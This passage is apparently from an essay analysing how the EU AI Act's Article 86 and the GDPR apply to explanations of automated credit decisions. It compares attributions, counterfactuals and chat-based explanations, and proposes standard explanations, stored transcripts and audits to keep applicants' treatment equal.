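The applicant may still be unable to use Article 86, because it covers only high-risk systems and the postponed sections include Article 6, which classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk. Under Article 111, which the Omnibus also rewrote, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the Chapter III rules begin only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

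A bank could argue from this that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 now, and won't owe one after December 2027 either until it redesigns its model. The applicant could reply that the legislators postponed the duties of banks and developers but not her right to an explanation, which they could easily have added to the list. The bank seems to have the better argument, because the limit in Article 111 applies to the whole Act, not just Chapter III. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives December 2027 for the rules on Annex III systems but has no entry for Article 86, so it doesn't settle the matter. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for requesting an explanation.

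### Which explanation would satisfy the law?

The Court of Justice named no technical method, so the following answers are readings of the rules and not settled law.

| Rule | List of attributions | Counterfactual statement | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, information about the logic | partly | probably, if the bank also names the data it used | only if it volunteers the required information |
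| GDPR, right to contest | can expose an improper factor | gives few grounds to object | can test an objection, but a human must be available to intervene |
| AI Act, Article 86 | covers the score, not the officer's decision | covers the score, not the officer's decision | can cover both, if the bank records the officer's reasons |

The Vienna court had asked whether a firm must always disclose how much each input influenced the score, which is roughly what attributions measure. The Court of Justice did not make this a minimum requirement. A complete list of attributions tells the applicant which data counted. But the bank could truthfully tell her that her income and debt weighed equally without revealing that changing either one would be enough to change the decision. That answer would sound much like what Dun & Bradstreet told CK.

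A counterfactual is closer to the Court's suggestion. But "With a debt of 8,000 euros, we would have approved you" describes only one change, whereas the Court referred to how far different data would alter the result. It also omits any other data the model used, such as her postcode. A few such changes and a full list of the data would be a stronger answer. The list would also help her find errors, although her right to check the data themselves comes from a separate part of Article 15.

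BEUC, the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must give people enough information to recognise a possible breach of the law and decide whether to complain. It cites the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who points out that the content of an explanation depends on the right it serves. For example, someone with a right to correct errors has to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination has to see which factors the decision relied on. This fits the judgment, because the Court tied the explanation to the right to contest.

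BEUC also wants explanations under Article 86 to let consumers detect whether a bank used biased data, failed to validate its system or had no effective human oversight. Feature attributions and counterfactuals do not contain this information, and Article 86 probably does not require it, since it mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. One applicant's case would rarely reveal such faults, so an authority that can inspect many cases is better placed to find them.

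Article 86 requires an explanation of the decision, which a person may have made. If the model recommended approval and the officer refused because he doubted a payslip, a SHAP chart would explain the favourable score but not the refusal. The bank has to record the officer's reason, and no method that examines only the model can supply it.

Dialogue has an advantage under these rules because an explanation must be intelligible to the person who receives it, and applicants misunderstand different things. But a bank can't meet its duty just by being ready to answer questions. The GDPR requires the explanation to be "easily accessible", and it hardly is if the applicant has to know the right question before she learns the main reason for the decision.

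### What dialogue costs

Two applicants who submit identical forms can get different explanations from a dialogue. This is partly intended, since one may need the baseline explained and the other may not. It becomes unequal treatment when only one learns of a ground to object or of a change that would lead to approval.

People who ask good questions will probably learn more from a dialogue, as the menu experiment by Mindlin and colleagues suggested. A bank's customers also differ in how well they write the language and how confidently they question an institution. Some people read charts better than others too, but two applicants would at least receive the same chart and could show it to an adviser. A dialogue system could narrow the gap by pointing out what a less skilled questioner had missed, but not if it only answers questions.

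The bank also chooses which functions the assistant can call, which follow-up questions it suggests and what it declines to discuss. The bank can therefore steer applicants away from contesting a decision without saying anything false. For example, an applicant who asks whether her age counted against her might get a brief answer and an offer to work out a repayment plan. The plan may be accurate and useful, but it would help her meet the model's criteria rather than contest the decision.

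One remedy is to give every applicant a fixed core explanation before any chat begins. For a loan, it could list the entries the bank used and their sources, and state what the model and the officer each contributed. It would name the main factors and the customer the bank compared the applicant with, give a few changes that would have reversed the refusal, and explain how to reach a person who can reconsider it. The bank would calculate these results the same way for everyone. BEUC similarly recommends that deployers explain significant decisions without being asked, and that those who think they owe no explanation give their reasons within a short deadline. A bank could apply the same rule whenever its assistant declines to answer a question about the decision. The core explanation has to stay short, and it guarantees only that applicants get the same information. Some will still misread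 it, so they need the dialogue afterwards.

The bank should also store the transcript and give the applicant a copy, so that an adviser or a court can see what the assistant told her, including any point where it changed the subject. Storing transcripts creates a privacy risk, because people may reveal an illness or a family quarrel while explaining why they fell behind with payments. The bank should keep transcripts out of later lending decisions and delete them once the time for a complaint has passed.

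An auditor can't tell from a transcript whether the answers were true. To make them checkable, the bank has to keep each computed result with the record, along with the input, settings and model version that produced it. If the bank updates its model in March and an auditor reruns a January question in June, the auditor needs the old version to tell whether a different score comes from the update or from an error in the original answer.

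With such records, an auditor can also test for unequal treatment by submitting the same application many times through scripted users, some fluent and some hesitant, some asking about debt and others about credit history. Each user should receive the whole core explanation. The same question about the same change should always produce the same score, and any difference in score is a fault. Differences in wording or order may only mean that the assistant adapted to the user.
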